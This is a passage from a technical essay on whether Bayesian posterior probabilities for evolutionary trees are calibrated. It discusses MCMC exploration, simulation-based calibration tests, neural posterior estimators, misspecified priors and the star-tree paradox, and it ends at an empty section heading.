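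So the cancellation does not refute Morrison. It shows that if the excess he describes were real, the analysis would be giving slightly too much probability to the few leading trees and slightly too little to the many trees it almost rules out. For a tree with a posterior of 0.9, that is overconfidence in the ordinary sense. The word fits less well for a tree with a posterior of 0.3, since the excess moves the posterior towards 0.5, but the analysis as a whole would still give the remaining trees too little probability.

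If a graph shows only the best-supported tree from each data set, the errors need not cancel. The weighted average is then informative, because it compares the average posterior of those trees with the share that were correct. Morrison does not say which trees the graphs include.

### Chains that miss part of the posterior

A real excess of confidence could come from the computation. The MCMC walk moves from tree to tree in small steps. When it proposes a less probable tree, it usually accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of that tree's posterior to the current tree's, so it seldom crosses a region of very improbable trees. If such regions separate groups of probable trees, the walk can stay in one group for the whole run, giving that group too much probability and the others too little. *Quantifying MCMC exploration of phylogenetic tree space* (2014) warns that samples from a single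 peak can look like a complete exploration and lead to mistakenly high confidence.

This problem can get worse with longer sequences. Suppose the path between two groups of good trees passes through a tree whose log-likelihood is lower by 0.02 for each position. With 100 positions, that tree is e² = 7.4 times less probable than the good ones, and the walk accepts a step to it about once in seven attempts. With 1,000 positions, it is e²⁰, or about 485 million, times less probable, so a run that worked well for the short sequences would almost never cross between the groups. Many programs reduce the problem by running additional "heated" walks, which accept bad steps more readily and occasionally swap places with the main walk.

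Poor exploration would thus produce what Morrison reported, a real excess that grows with sequence length although the model is correct. But exploration would have to be very poor to cause an excess of 0.05. A simple model gives an idea of the size. Suppose there are K possible trees, and their exact posteriors vary between data sets so that one or two trees usually have most of the probability (formally, they follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with total weight one). Suppose also that a run is worth m independent draws from the exact posterior. Among trees that take up a share s of such a run, the average exact posterior is

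(1/K + m × s) / (1 + m),

so the stated probability s is too high by (s − 1/K) / (1 + m).

With 105 trees and an MCMC run equivalent to only ten independent draws, a stated probability of 0.5 is too high by 0.045. With a run equivalent to 1,000 draws, it is too high by 0.0005, a difference too small to see on a graph. Biologists typically collect thousands of samples, but successive samples resemble each other, so they are equivalent to fewer independent draws, and it is hard to tell how many. Magee, Karcher and colleagues (2024) write in *How Trustworthy Is Your Tree?* that after decades of use, it is still difficult to judge how well a given MCMC run has explored the possible trees.

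The shape of the excess counts somewhat against this explanation. In the simple model, the excess increases with the stated probability and is largest near 1, because a walk that never leaves one tree gives that tree a probability of 1. With ten draws, the excess near 1 would be 0.09. Morrison found that the excess disappeared near 1, but this is not decisive, because the top bin for long sequences contains many easy data sets, in which the walk has only one good tree to find. A few bad runs among hundreds of good ones would barely change that bin, but they would have a visible effect on the middle bins, which contain few trees.

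A mismatch between the priors could also cause a real excess. For example, if the simulation drew branch lengths from a slightly different distribution than the program assumed, the posteriors would be off even though the substitution models matched. Small errors in reading values from printed graphs are possible too. Binning error is a weaker explanation, because plotting a bin's midpoint instead of its average posterior shifts a point by at most 0.025 when bins are 0.05 wide, and usually by much less in the middle of the scale.

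### What would separate the explanations

It is impossible to tell from the published graphs whether the result is due to chance or to a fault in the runs. Repeating the simulations with more data sets and with longer runs could distinguish the possible causes, because these changes would affect each cause differently.

| Cause of the excess | With more simulated data sets | With longer MCMC runs |
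|---|---|---|
| Chance scatter | Shrinks towards zero | No systematic change |
| Poor exploration of the trees | Remains | Shrinks towards zero |
| Different priors in simulation and analysis | Remains | Remains |

A standard error of 0.01 in a given middle bin would require 2,500 trees there. If one data set in a hundred puts a tree in that bin, as in the coin example with 100 tosses, it would take 250,000 data sets to get that many.

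Testing whether chance explains the excess would take less computation, because an analyst could reuse the original output. For each data set, the analyst would pick a "true" tree at random, with each tree's chance of being picked equal to its stated posterior probability, so the posteriors would be calibrated by design. The analyst would then sort the trees into the same 20 bins, calculate Morrison's t, and repeat this several thousand times. The share of repetitions with a t of 2.3 or more would show how often chance alone produces such an excess. This method accounts for sparse bins and for the links between trees in the same data set. If chance rarely produced such an excess, the next step would be to rerun the data sets in the middle bins from several starting trees and see whether their posteriors change.

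Whether Morrison's prediction for longer sequences is right depends on what caused the excess. If it was chance, it gives no reason to expect an excess in longer sequences. If the runs explored the trees poorly, the excess could well be larger for real alignments of many thousands of positions, but longer runs or better algorithms would reduce it. Neither explanation supports the view that exact posteriors under a correct model become overconfident with more data. His advice to treat posteriors as optimistic may still be sensible for real sequences, because every substitution model is simpler than real evolution, and there was a large excess in the simulations that used too simple a model.

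### Other simulations with matching priors

Like Huelsenbeck and Rannala, Yang and Rannala (2005), in *Branch-length prior influences Bayesian posterior probability of phylogeny*, drew the parameters of their simulated trees from the prior. The two studies share an author, Bruce Rannala, but used separate simulations. According to Kolaczkowski and Thornton, who were not trying to defend Bayesian methods, such studies found that the average posterior of a group of inferred trees matched the share of those trees that were correct. The two no longer matched when Yang and Rannala analyzed the data with priors that differed from those used in the simulation.

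This is good evidence against a large excess but weak evidence against a small one in the middle bins, because an average over all inferred trees gives most weight to the confidently inferred ones. In the coin example with 100 tosses, only 3.2 per cent of trials end with a posterior between 0.25 and 0.75. An excess of 0.05 confined to those trials would raise the overall average by 0.0016, too little to detect without a very large simulation.

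Kolaczkowski and Thornton also present what looks like a direct counterexample to the theorem. It has 16 equally probable cases, two branching orders with eight sets of branch lengths each, and the analysis uses exactly these cases as its prior. For each case they constructed an ideal data set, in which every pattern of nucleotides occurs exactly as often as expected. They report that the Bayesian analysis picked the wrong branching order in half of the cases, each time with a posterior above 0.99, while maximum likelihood was always right. Each branching order was inferred as often as it was true. If this were correct, posteriors above 0.99 would be right only half the time under a perfect model and prior.

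A correct calculation cannot give that result. In an ideal data set, no case fits better than the one that generated it. Each of the eight cases with the wrong branching order therefore has at most the same posterior as the true case, so the wrong branching order has a posterior of at most 8/9, or 0.889. As the sequences get longer, the posterior of the true case rises relative to the others, and the posterior of the wrong branching order falls towards zero.

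Kolaczkowski and Thornton's mistake is probably in how they averaged over branch lengths. To explain why the bias should grow with sequence length, they average the probability of each column over all possible branch lengths and then multiply the averages. This treats every column as if it had evolved on its own randomly chosen set of branch lengths. In the model, all columns share one set, so the calculation should multiply the column probabilities for each set of branch lengths and then average the products.

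Averaging before multiplying can give a very different result from multiplying before averaging. Suppose one hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and the other is that it is biased, with a chance of heads of either 0.2 or 0.8, equally likely. The average chance of heads on a single toss is 0.5 under both hypotheses. Multiplying these averages would make ten heads in a row equally probable under both, so the tosses would provide no evidence for either. The correct probability of ten heads from the biased coin is the average of 0.8¹⁰ and 0.2¹⁰, which is 0.054. For the fair coin it is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.001, so ten heads favour the biased coin by about 55 to 1.

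In *Consistency of Bayesian inference of resolved phylogenetic trees* (2010), which Morrison cites, Mike Steel proved that under general conditions, the probability that the tree with the highest posterior is the true tree approaches 1 as sequences get longer, provided that the true tree has no simultaneous splits. His proof answered the wider suggestion that Bayesian analysis might settle on a wrong tree as data accumulate.

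## How can a computed posterior be tested for calibration?

A program's approximation of a posterior can be miscalibrated even when the likelihood and the prior are right. Morrison's graphs could not show whether poor exploration of the trees caused the excess, but testing the program directly can reveal such errors.

### Runs that agree and are wrong

An MCMC run can get stuck in one group of good trees, especially with long sequences. *Quantifying MCMC exploration of phylogenetic tree space* looked for such groups in posteriors from real data. It linked trees that differ by a single cut-and-reattach move, the kind of step most programs take, and found that separate groups were common even with fairly few species. Adding heated walks made it much easier for runs to cross between groups.

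Biologists usually check a run by comparing it with a second one, but the same study concluded that two runs are too few. Suppose two groups of trees have equal posterior probability and each run ends up in one of them at random. Two runs will then end up in the same group half the time and seem to agree perfectly. Even four runs will all end up in the same group one time in eight.

The most extreme examples involve sequences that break the model's assumptions. Mossel and Vigoda proved in 2005 that if some positions evolved on one tree and the rest on a very different one, a run can appear to settle quickly but take exponentially long to reach the posterior. *Phylogeny of Mixture Models* extends the result to positions that share a branching order but differ in how fast they changed along each branch.

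### Ranking the truth among the draws

Checking a program requires cases with known answers, and simulation can supply them. Cook, Gelman and Rubin proposed a test of this kind in 2006. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, gave it the form that most people now use:

1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from that value.
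3. Run the program on the data and keep, say, 99 independent draws from the posterior it computes.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws are smaller than the true value. This count is the rank of the truth, and it can be anything from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the program is correct, the histogram of ranks is flat apart from chance. Given the simulated data, the true value is a random draw from the exact posterior. A correct program adds 99 more draws from the same distribution, so the true value has a 1 in 100 chance of holding each rank, from smallest to largest.

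Branching orders have no natural ranking, so a test of a tree program needs a quantity calculated from the tree. This can be a number, such as the tree's total length, or a yes-or-no quantity, such as whether the tree contains a certain clade. With a yes-or-no quantity, many draws tie with the true value. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) shows that choosing the true value's rank at random among the tied places keeps the histogram of ranks flat for a correct program.

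The original version of the test, by Cook, Gelman and Rubin, used quantiles instead of ranks. It estimated the share of the posterior below the true value and converted it to a z-score. But with 100 draws, the true value falls below or above all of them about 2 per cent of the time even if the program is correct, and the z-score is then infinite. When Talts and colleagues applied this test to a simple regression in Stan, which handles such problems very accurately, it wrongly indicated serious errors, but using ranks avoids this false alarm.

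### What the shape of the histogram means

A posterior that is too narrow gives a U-shaped histogram of ranks. If the exact posterior is a bell curve and the program computes one with the right centre but half the right width, the true value often falls below or above most of the draws. The lowest and highest tenths of the ranks each receive 26 per cent of the simulations instead of 10 per cent. The program's 95 per cent intervals contain the true value only 67 per cent of the time.

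If the computed posterior is twice as wide as it should be, the true value usually falls near the middle of the draws, so the histogram of ranks has a hump in the middle. The middle fifth of the ranks contains 39 per cent of the simulations, and the lowest and highest tenths contain about half a per cent each. If the posterior is shifted to one side, the histogram tilts, because the true value ranks high too often when the draws are generally too small.

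The stuck runs described above would also produce a U-shaped histogram. Suppose again that there are two equally probable groups of trees, every tree in the first is shorter than every tree in the second, and each run explores one group at random. In half the simulations, the true tree is in the other group, so it is shorter or longer than all 99 draws. In 1,000 simulations, ranks 0 and 99 would get about 255 each, compared with about 10 each from a correct program.

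However, a U can also appear when the run is sampling the posterior properly, because successive MCMC draws resemble each other. They form clusters, and the true value tends to fall outside them. In the extreme case where all 99 draws were identical, the true value would always have rank 0 or 99, even if the repeated value were a fair draw from the posterior. Talts and colleagues therefore keep only some of the draws, such as every tenth or hundredth, depending on how strongly they are correlated. If the U remains after this thinning, it is good evidence that the run is not sampling the posterior properly.

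Talts and colleagues tried the test on several analyses with known or suspected faults. When they drew a regression slope from a prior ten times as wide as the one in the analysis, the histogram was U-shaped even though the computation was accurate. The test therefore also detects a mismatch between the simulation and analysis priors, which is another possible cause of Morrison's excess. Talts and colleagues also found large errors in a fast method that fits a simple curve to the posterior instead of sampling from it. For a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, the histogram from 1,000 simulations looked acceptable, but a plot of the cumulative share of ranks showed a small bias.

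### Software that ignores the data

A program that always returns the prior passes the test as described so far, because the truth and the program's 99 draws all come from the prior, so the ranks are uniform. Cockayne and colleagues describe this uninformative but calibrated procedure, and for many years statisticians thought simulation-based calibration could never detect it.

Modrák and colleagues show that the test can detect a program that returns the prior instead of the posterior, if the ranking also uses the data. They calculate the likelihood of the simulated data under the true value and under each draw, then rank the true value among the draws by likelihood. Because the true value produced the data, the data are usually more probable under it than under a random draw from the prior. If the program returns the prior, the ranks of the true value therefore cluster near the top.

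In their example, the task was to estimate two averages from three observations. A program that returned the prior passed every check based on the averages alone, but the likelihood check detected the error after a few simulations. When a program ignored one of the three observations, detecting the error took about 20 simulations. When the program ignored one of 20 observations, the likelihood of the whole data set barely revealed the error even after 1,000 simulations, because the posterior was almost right. The likelihood of the ignored observation alone revealed the error fairly quickly, but an analyst would have to suspect that observation first.

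The likelihood check also detected an error in a program that computed the right posterior for each average separately but left out the correlation between them. Modrák and colleagues prove that any error in a posterior will show up in the ranks of some quantity. But their general method for constructing that quantity requires the correct posterior, so in practice analysts have to choose quantities that seem likely to reveal mistakes.

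### Errors in rare regions

The test also averages over the whole prior, so it can miss errors that affect few simulations. Suppose a program fails on 1 per cent of the data sets generated from the prior, always giving the truth a rank near 0. In 500 simulations, with the ranks sorted into 20 bins, a correct program would put about 25 in the lowest bin, give or take 5. The faulty program would put about 30 there, which could easily happen by chance. Errors can also cancel if the program's estimates are too low in one region of the prior and too high in another.

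This is a serious problem for evolutionary trees because there are so many possible trees that a few hundred draws from the prior will probably include none of those that a particular data set supports. So a program could do well on all the simulated data sets and fail on the real one.

*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) focuses the test on parameter values that are plausible given the real data. It draws the "true" values from the posterior for the real data instead of from the prior. It then simulates a new data set from each true value, analyses the real and simulated data together, and ranks the true value among the resulting draws. The ranks should again be uniform, because the posterior from one data set serves as the prior for the next.

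Säilynoja and colleagues give an example with 50 groups of five observations each. There are two mathematically equivalent ways to write the model in Stan, and 500 rounds of the ordinary test showed no problem with either. They then ran the posterior version of the test on two data sets. One way of writing the model was miscalibrated on the data set with large differences between groups and little noise, and the other was miscalibrated on the data set with small differences and much noise. The ordinary test had averaged over both kinds of data. Stan had also issued warnings in these cases, but they didn't indicate the size or direction of the errors.

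The two tests disagreed in the opposite way for a model of hare and lynx numbers. The ordinary test suggested a problem, but the posterior version found none near the historical records. The prior had generated many implausible populations that were difficult to analyse, and a user interested only in the historical records does not need to fix the program for those populations.

The posterior version has its own weakness because its "true" values come from the program under test. Säilynoja and colleagues argue that a faulty program is very unlikely to stay consistent with itself when it gets more data. That seems right for most errors, but not for a missed group of trees. If every run finds only the first of two groups, all the "true" trees come from that group, the simulated data support it, and the program finds it again. Its results are exactly those of a correct analysis whose prior excludes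 the second group, so the ranks are uniform. Checking for missed groups still requires runs from very different starting trees.

### Dating languages and horseflies

King used both versions to test BEAST 2, a widely used program for dating evolutionary trees. One data set had 1,336 sets of related words from Indo-European languages, with dates from extinct languages such as those known from ancient texts. The other had 1,174 positions of RNA-coding sequence from horseflies, with prior age ranges for three of the splits in the tree. Each test used 100 simulated data sets.

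Calibration was good for both data sets and in both versions of the test. Large errors in the dates would have been obvious, but the test could have missed small ones. If a program's 95 per cent intervals contained the truth only 90 per cent of the time, at least 90 out of 100 would still contain it in about 58 per cent of such tests.

For most quantities, adding simulated data did not make the posterior narrower. King simulated vocabularies on language trees as young as 6,000 years and as old as 13,000 years. Analysing each one together with the real vocabulary still gave an age of around 8,000 years for the family. This happens because words and DNA sequences contain information about the amount of change along a branch, which is the rate of change multiplied by time. A tree half as old with changes twice as fast predicts the same data. Once the amount of change is well known, only better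 information about rates or dates can narrow the ages. King got the same result after replacing the real vocabulary with a simulated one, which supports this explanation.

It also means that the posterior version was a weak test of the dates. If new data hardly change the posterior, a program that ignored the data would also pass. BEAST 2 used the new data, since its estimates of some substitution parameters became more precise. The ordinary test is better evidence for the dates, because its posteriors followed the true ages of most splits.

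King notes that no direct simulator exists for these tree models, so the "true" trees came from the program's own MCMC algorithm, run without data. An error in how the program handles the tree prior could therefore affect the simulation and the analysis in the same way and go unnoticed. For the languages, King also fixed the branching order, so that test could not show whether the program moves well between branching orders.

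A program can be well calibrated on this test even when its model is wrong, because every simulated data set comes from that model. The program passed even though King found that the models of how lineages split and die out fitted both data sets imperfectly. For example, trees simulated from the fitted language model differed somewhat in total length from the inferred trees. King concludes that earlier published dates were not simply the product of software bugs. The estimate that Indo-European is about 8,000 years old still depends on the model's assumptions about rates and dates, which no test of this kind can check.

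### Neural networks that output posteriors

For many scientific models, researchers can easily simulate data but can't practically calculate the likelihood. They can instead train a neural network on simulated pairs of true values and data to output an approximate posterior for any data set they give it. The trained network takes well under a second per data set, so researchers can run thousands of calibration tests quickly.

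*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) tested seven simulation-based inference methods, five of them using neural networks, on seven problems that included measuring the masses of colliding black holes. The tests assumed that the simulator was exactly right, so any miscalibration came from approximating the posterior. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem, meaning that its credible regions contained the true values less often than stated. Overconfidence was generally worse with fewer training simulations, but even the largest number, about 131,000, did not guarantee calibration. Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently helped, although some averages were still overconfident.

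Newer results are mixed. *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026) reports flat rank histograms for all 16 quantities in a model of double stars, based on 4,999 simulated systems. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) found mild overconfidence in 200 tests on a model of a damped oscillator. A network can also pass the ordinary test and still be miscalibrated near the real data. Säilynoja and colleagues trained networks for two models of human decision-making, and both passed the ordinary test. But when they ran the posterior version with real experimental data, one network was badly miscalibrated for the average time the brain takes to process an image.

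In *Sample-Size Extrapolation in Simulation-Based Inference via Statistical Scaling*, Sun, Fang and Nicholls (2026) give the clearest case of overconfidence that grows with data. They trained networks on data sets of 5 to 20 observations and tested them on up to 100. In one task, each observation was a record of a simulated epidemic, and the network inferred the rates of infection and recovery. The table compares a standard network with one that starts from a conventional estimate of the rates and has a built-in rule for how fast the posterior should narrow.

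| Observations | Standard network: 95% regions containing the truth | Standard network: width relative to the exact posterior | Network with built-in rule: 95% regions containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 1.5 | 94% |
| 20 | 97% | 1.8 | 93% |
| 50 | 63% | 2.4 | 95% |
| 100 | 38% | 3.8 | 97% |

The standard network's regions were too wide at every dataset size, so its overconfidence at 50 and 100 observations must come from putting them in the wrong place. Sun and colleagues explain that such errors matter more with more data because the width of the exact posterior shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, while a network's error in locating its centre need not shrink.

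For example, suppose a network gets the posterior's width right but places its centre half a standard deviation off at 20 observations. Its 95 per cent intervals then contain the truth 92 per cent of the time. If the error stays the same size as the posterior narrows, it equals 1.1 standard deviations at 100 observations, and the intervals contain the truth 80 per cent of the time. At 2,000 observations it equals five standard deviations, and the intervals almost never contain the truth.

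This overconfidence grows with data even though the simulator and the prior are exactly right. Morrison thought he had found the same thing in MCMC results. The network's overconfidence contradicts no theorem, because the network's output is not the exact posterior. It also does not occur in every task. When Sun and colleagues used the same kind of network to estimate the average of a bell curve, its 95 per cent regions contained the truth at least 96 per cent of the time at every dataset size. The built-in rule does not fully correct the overconfidence. In a predator-prey model with 100 observations, it raised the share of regions containing the truth from 56 per cent to only 79 per cent.

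## What happens when the truth is fixed or the prior is wrong?

A trained network can become overconfident with more data because its output only approximates the posterior. An exact posterior can also be miscalibrated, even with the right likelihood, if the true answers are not drawn from the prior. Whether more data helps depends on how the prior is wrong.

### Wrong prior odds

For two hypotheses, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the prior odds are wrong by some factor, the posterior odds are wrong by the same factor, no matter what data are collected or how much. Suppose again that a coin's chance of heads is 0.4 or 0.6, but that only one coin in ten is a 0.6 coin. The right prior odds for 0.6 are 1 to 9. An analyst who uses 1 to 1 gets posterior odds that are nine times too high, and so reports a probability of 0.9 when the correct posterior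 is 0.5.

This is as true after 10,000 tosses as after ten. The curve on a reliability diagram is the same for any number of tosses and lies below the diagonal, so more tosses do not improve the calibration of conclusions with a stated probability of 0.9.

But such conclusions become rare as the number of tosses grows, because the likelihood ratio is then usually so large or so small that a factor of nine hardly matters. The stated posterior differs from the correct one by more than 0.1 in 85 per cent of trials with ten tosses, but in only 7 per cent of trials with a hundred. The average posterior for 0.6 should be 0.1, since one coin in ten is a 0.6 coin, but it is 0.38 with ten tosses and 0.126 with a hundred.

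### Bounds and intervals at a fixed truth

When the unknown quantity can take any value, more data also reduce the effect of the prior, and statisticians have worked out how fast. Suppose an analyst takes n measurements of a quantity, which have a standard deviation of 1, and uses a bell-shaped prior centred on 0 with the same standard deviation. The true value is fixed at 2, which is fairly improbable under this prior. The table gives the coverage of the 95 per cent upper bound (the quantity has a 95 per cent posterior probability of being below it), the corresponding lower bound, and the 90 per cent interval between them.

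| Measurements | Upper bound is above the truth | Lower bound is below the truth | Interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.3% | 99.1% | 85.4% |
| 100 | 92.7% | 96.8% | 89.5% |
| 1,000 | 94.3% | 95.6% | 89.95% |

The prior pulls the estimate towards zero by 2/(n + 1) on average, and the posterior's standard deviation is 1/√(n + 1). The pull therefore shrinks like 1/√n relative to the posterior's width, and the coverage error of each bound shrinks at the same rate. The errors of the two bounds have opposite signs and largely cancel, so the interval's coverage error shrinks faster, like 1/n. The same rates hold generally for smooth models with a smooth prior that does not rule out the truth.

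In 1963 Welch and Peers showed that the right choice of prior can reduce the error of one-sided bounds to order 1/n as well. For models with a single unknown parameter, this "matching" prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish nearby values of the parameter. A flat prior may not match. For example, someone might record ten waiting times between random events to estimate the rate at which they occur. With a flat prior on the rate, the 95 per cent lower bound is below the true rate only 90 per cent of the time. With the matching prior, which is proportional to 1/rate, the bound is below the true rate exactly 95 per cent of the time.

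Flat priors do give exact coverage when the parameter only shifts the distribution of the data up or down. Fraser (2011), in *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?*, credits Dennis Lindley with proving in 1958 that posterior bounds agree with conventional confidence bounds only in models that can be put in this form. Fraser argues that the posterior is otherwise just an approximation to confidence, and a poor one if the model is strongly curved or has many parameters. He adds that Bayes' rule turns two probability distributions into a third, so if the prior is only a mathematical convenience, the result is not a probability either. With few parameters and many observations, the rates above make this objection much less important in practice.

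There is less reason for comfort when samples are small. Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, note that psychologists often have small samples and use default priors that represent nobody's beliefs. They propose adjusting posterior regions to have the right coverage at every fixed truth. If a region contains the truth at least 95 per cent of the time for each possible truth, it also does so for any mixture of truths, so the prior no longer has to be right. In their simulations of a regression model, the unadjusted regions contained the truth too rarely under some ways of generating the true parameters, but the adjusted regions did not.

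This remedy does not work for the probability of a single hypothesis. When the truth is fixed, the hypothesis is either true every time or false every time, so its posterior could match the frequency only if it were always 1 or always 0. The posterior for a branching order can therefore be calibrated only over a population of trees, and whether it is calibrated depends on the population.

### Priors that expect long branches

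Kolaczkowski and Thornton say that biologists mostly use the default branch-length priors of common programs, such as a uniform distribution from 0 to 5 changes per position or an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1.

Yang and Rannala found in their 2005 simulations that the posteriors of trees are sensitive to the prior on the lengths of internal branches, those between one split and the next. Priors that favoured long internal branches produced high posteriors for trees, and uniform priors with a high upper limit pushed the posteriors of clades towards 0 and 1.

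For example, suppose a mint makes coins whose chances of heads vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.01. An analyst who assumes the standard deviation is 0.1 has to say whether each coin is biased towards heads or tails. The direction of the bias corresponds to the branching order, and its size to the length of the internal branch. The following figures are based on normal distributions for both the biases and the number of heads.

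| Tosses | Average posterior for the favoured side | Share of coins for which that side is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.7% | 52.0% |
| 100 | 73.5% | 56.3% |
| 1,000 | 77.5% | 68.0% |
| 10,000 | 86.6% | 85.2% |

The analyst expects most coins to be clearly biased and so takes a modest excess of heads as a sign of bias, when it is usually luck. The average overconfidence grows from about 14 percentage points with ten tosses to 17 with a hundred. It then shrinks, because thousands of tosses are enough to detect even the small biases these coins have.

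A wrong prior can make overconfidence grow with more data, but only up to a point. An accidental mismatch between the simulation and analysis priors could therefore produce the growing excess that Morrison reported.

### A coin with no bias

The smaller the true biases are, the more tosses it takes for the overconfidence to disappear. If every coin is exactly fair, it never disappears. *Polytomies and Bayesian Phylogenetic Inference* (Lewis, Holder and Holsinger, 2005) discusses an analyst who tosses a fair coin and considers only "biased towards heads" and "biased towards tails", with a uniform prior on the chance of heads. In the paper's three simulated runs, 6 heads in 10 tosses gives a posterior of 0.73 for a heads bias, 48 in 100 gives 0.65 for a tails bias, and 475 in 1,000 gives 0.94 for a tails bias.

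After many tosses of a fair coin, the posterior probability that it is biased towards either given side is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. About 10 per cent of large data sets therefore give one side a posterior above 0.95, and 2 per cent give one above 0.99, however many tosses they contain. The posterior depends on how many standard errors the number of heads is from half the tosses. That distance typically grows in proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, and so does the standard error. A shortfall of 25 heads in 1,000 tosses is 1.58 standard errors, and so is a shortfall of 790 in a million. Both give a posterior of 0.94 for a tails bias.

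The analyst's estimate of the chance of heads converges to 0.5. Only the answer about which side the coin favors stays erratic, because the coin favors neither side and the prior gives zero probability to it being exactly fair.

### Star trees

In 2002 Suzuki and colleagues noticed that a long alignment from a four-species star tree, in which all lineages split at once, sometimes gives one of the three possible unrooted branching orders a very high posterior. Most people would expect each order to get about 1/3, which is why the result became known as the star-tree paradox. The 2002 study was mainly about wrong substitution models, so it was unclear whether the star tree alone could cause the effect.

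Lewis and colleagues tested this by using the Jukes–Cantor model both to simulate the sequences and to analyse them. They simulated 25 data sets with one position each and 25 with 100,000. With one position, all three posteriors were between 0.32 and 0.35 in 24 of the 25 cases. With 100,000 positions, the highest posterior was above 0.8 in five cases and above 0.95 in two, and the maximum was 0.989. In other cases, the three were still nearly equal. They conjectured that posteriors become less predictable as sequences get longer, but cautioned that the uniform distribution for coins need not carry over to trees.

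In *The Bayesian "Star Paradox" Persists for Long Finite Sequences* (2007), Steel and Matsen considered three species and a prior that gives the three rooted trees equal probability and the same smooth distribution of branch lengths. They proved that, for any threshold below 1, such as 0.999, the chance that a given tree's posterior exceeds the threshold does not fall to zero as the sequences get longer.

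For simplicity, the proof uses characters with two states instead of four nucleotides. A column in which species 3 differs from the other two supports the tree that pairs species 1 and 2, and so on for the other trees. On a star tree, the three kinds of supporting column are equally probable, but their numbers differ by chance. The proof has three steps:

1. For any constant c, the columns that support the first tree outnumber each of the other two kinds by at least c√n with a probability that stays above some positive value, however long the sequences are.
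2. Given such a surplus, the posterior of the first tree is larger than that of either rival by a factor of at least a constant times c², for long enough sequences. The constant depends on the prior but not on the sequence length.
3. Choosing a large enough c makes this factor as large as desired, which pushes the posterior of the first tree above the threshold.

The second step is the hard one, because the likelihood has to be averaged over branch lengths. If the branches are so long that the sequences are almost random, all three trees fit equally well and the surplus favors none of them. Steel and Matsen show that such branch lengths contribute little to the average, because they would produce far fewer constant columns than the data contain.

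The theorem does not say how often high posteriors occur. Susko (2008), in *On the Distributions of Bootstrap Support and Posterior Distributions for a Star Tree*, derived their distribution for very long sequences. With three species, let Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ measure the surplus or shortage of columns supporting each tree, in standard errors. They add up to zero. The posterior of tree j is then

exp(Zⱼ²/2) Φ(Zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Zₖ²/2) Φ(Zₖ),

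where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. According to this formula, about 4 per cent of very long data sets give some tree a posterior above 0.95, compared with 10 per cent for the coin. For four species, Susko compared the theory with 1,000 simulated alignments of 25,000 positions and found a very close fit when all the branches had equal lengths.

### Ideal data and long data

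In *Is There a Star Tree Paradox?* (2006), Kolaczkowski and Thornton disagreed that there was a paradox. They constructed ideal data sets in which every column pattern occurs exactly as often as expected on a star tree, found that the posteriors of the three trees were all close to 1/3, and concluded that false support disappears with infinite data.

Steel and Matsen replied that the limit of a function of random data need not equal the function of the limit. For the coin, the ideal data set has exactly as many heads as tails and gives each side a posterior of 0.5 however many tosses there are. But real tosses seldom split evenly, and the probability of an even split falls from 2.5 per cent for 1,000 tosses to 0.08 per cent for a million. The share of heads approaches one half, but the posterior depends on the deviation from one half multiplied by √n, and that product does not approach zero.

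Kolaczkowski and Thornton had themselves warned that ideal data do not show what happens in large data sets with some random error. Their simulations of such data supported the other side. Susko reports that the posteriors varied as much as before even with ten million positions, and that some were above 0.95. In a later review of the dispute, *Bayesian Long Branch Attraction Bias and Corrections*, Susko (2015) considers it conclusively settled that the phenomenon is real.

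### Long branches and a corrected formula

If the branches of the star tree have equal lengths, the errors favour each branching order equally often, but unequal branches break this symmetry. Kolaczkowski and Thornton's 2009 study used star trees with two long branches (0.75 changes per position) and two short ones (0.05). With the correct model and moderately long sequences, the Bayesian analysis chose the tree that pairs the two long branches more than 70 per cent of the time. That tree's average posterior was about 0.6. Maximum likelihood chose each tree equally often.

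Susko's 2008 theory explains the bias as a result of averaging over branch lengths. The tree that pairs the long branches fits the data reasonably well over a wider range of branch lengths than the other trees do, so averaging favours it.

Kolaczkowski and Thornton also reported that the bias grew with sequence length, and gave a formula implying that support for the wrong tree must approach certainty. In *Correction* (2010), they withdrew the formula, which averaged over branch lengths incorrectly. After recalculating with ideal data, they found that the bias on the star tree neither grows nor declines quickly with sequence length. This agrees with Susko's theory, in which longer sequences narrow the range of well-fitting branch lengths by the same factor for all three trees, so the advantage of the long-branch tree stays the same.

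The bias is substantial. In Susko's 2015 simulations with 1,000 positions and short branches of 0.05, the long-branch tree had a posterior above 0.8 about 40 per cent of the time, and only slightly less often with 25,000 positions.

If the true tree has an internal branch, however short, enough data overcome the bias. For a difficult tree with two separated long branches, the corrected calculation favours the wrong tree up to about 100,000 positions and the true tree after that, with growing support. Kolaczkowski and Thornton now consider the Bayesian method biased but probably consistent, meaning that it finds such a tree with enough data if the model is right. This agrees with Steel's 2010 proof, which holds for all positive branch lengths and also covers inferring species trees from several genes, each with its own history.

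*Asymptotic guarantees for Bayesian phylogenetic tree reconstruction* (Kirichenko, Kelly and Koskela, 2025) extended the result to branch lengths, proving that the posterior concentrates on the true branching order and the true branch lengths together. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error shrinks like one over the square root of the sequence length. The proof covers commonly used priors and needs no upper or lower limit on the branch lengths.

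We can't infer from consistency how much data a given tree requires. If a coin has a 0.51 chance of heads, it typically takes about 6,800 tosses for the posterior for a heads bias to reach 0.95. If the chance is 0.501, it takes about 680,000, because detecting a bias one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many tosses. Similarly, for any sequence length, some trees have internal branches so short that the posteriors behave almost as they would if the true tree were a star tree.

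### Giving the star tree a chance

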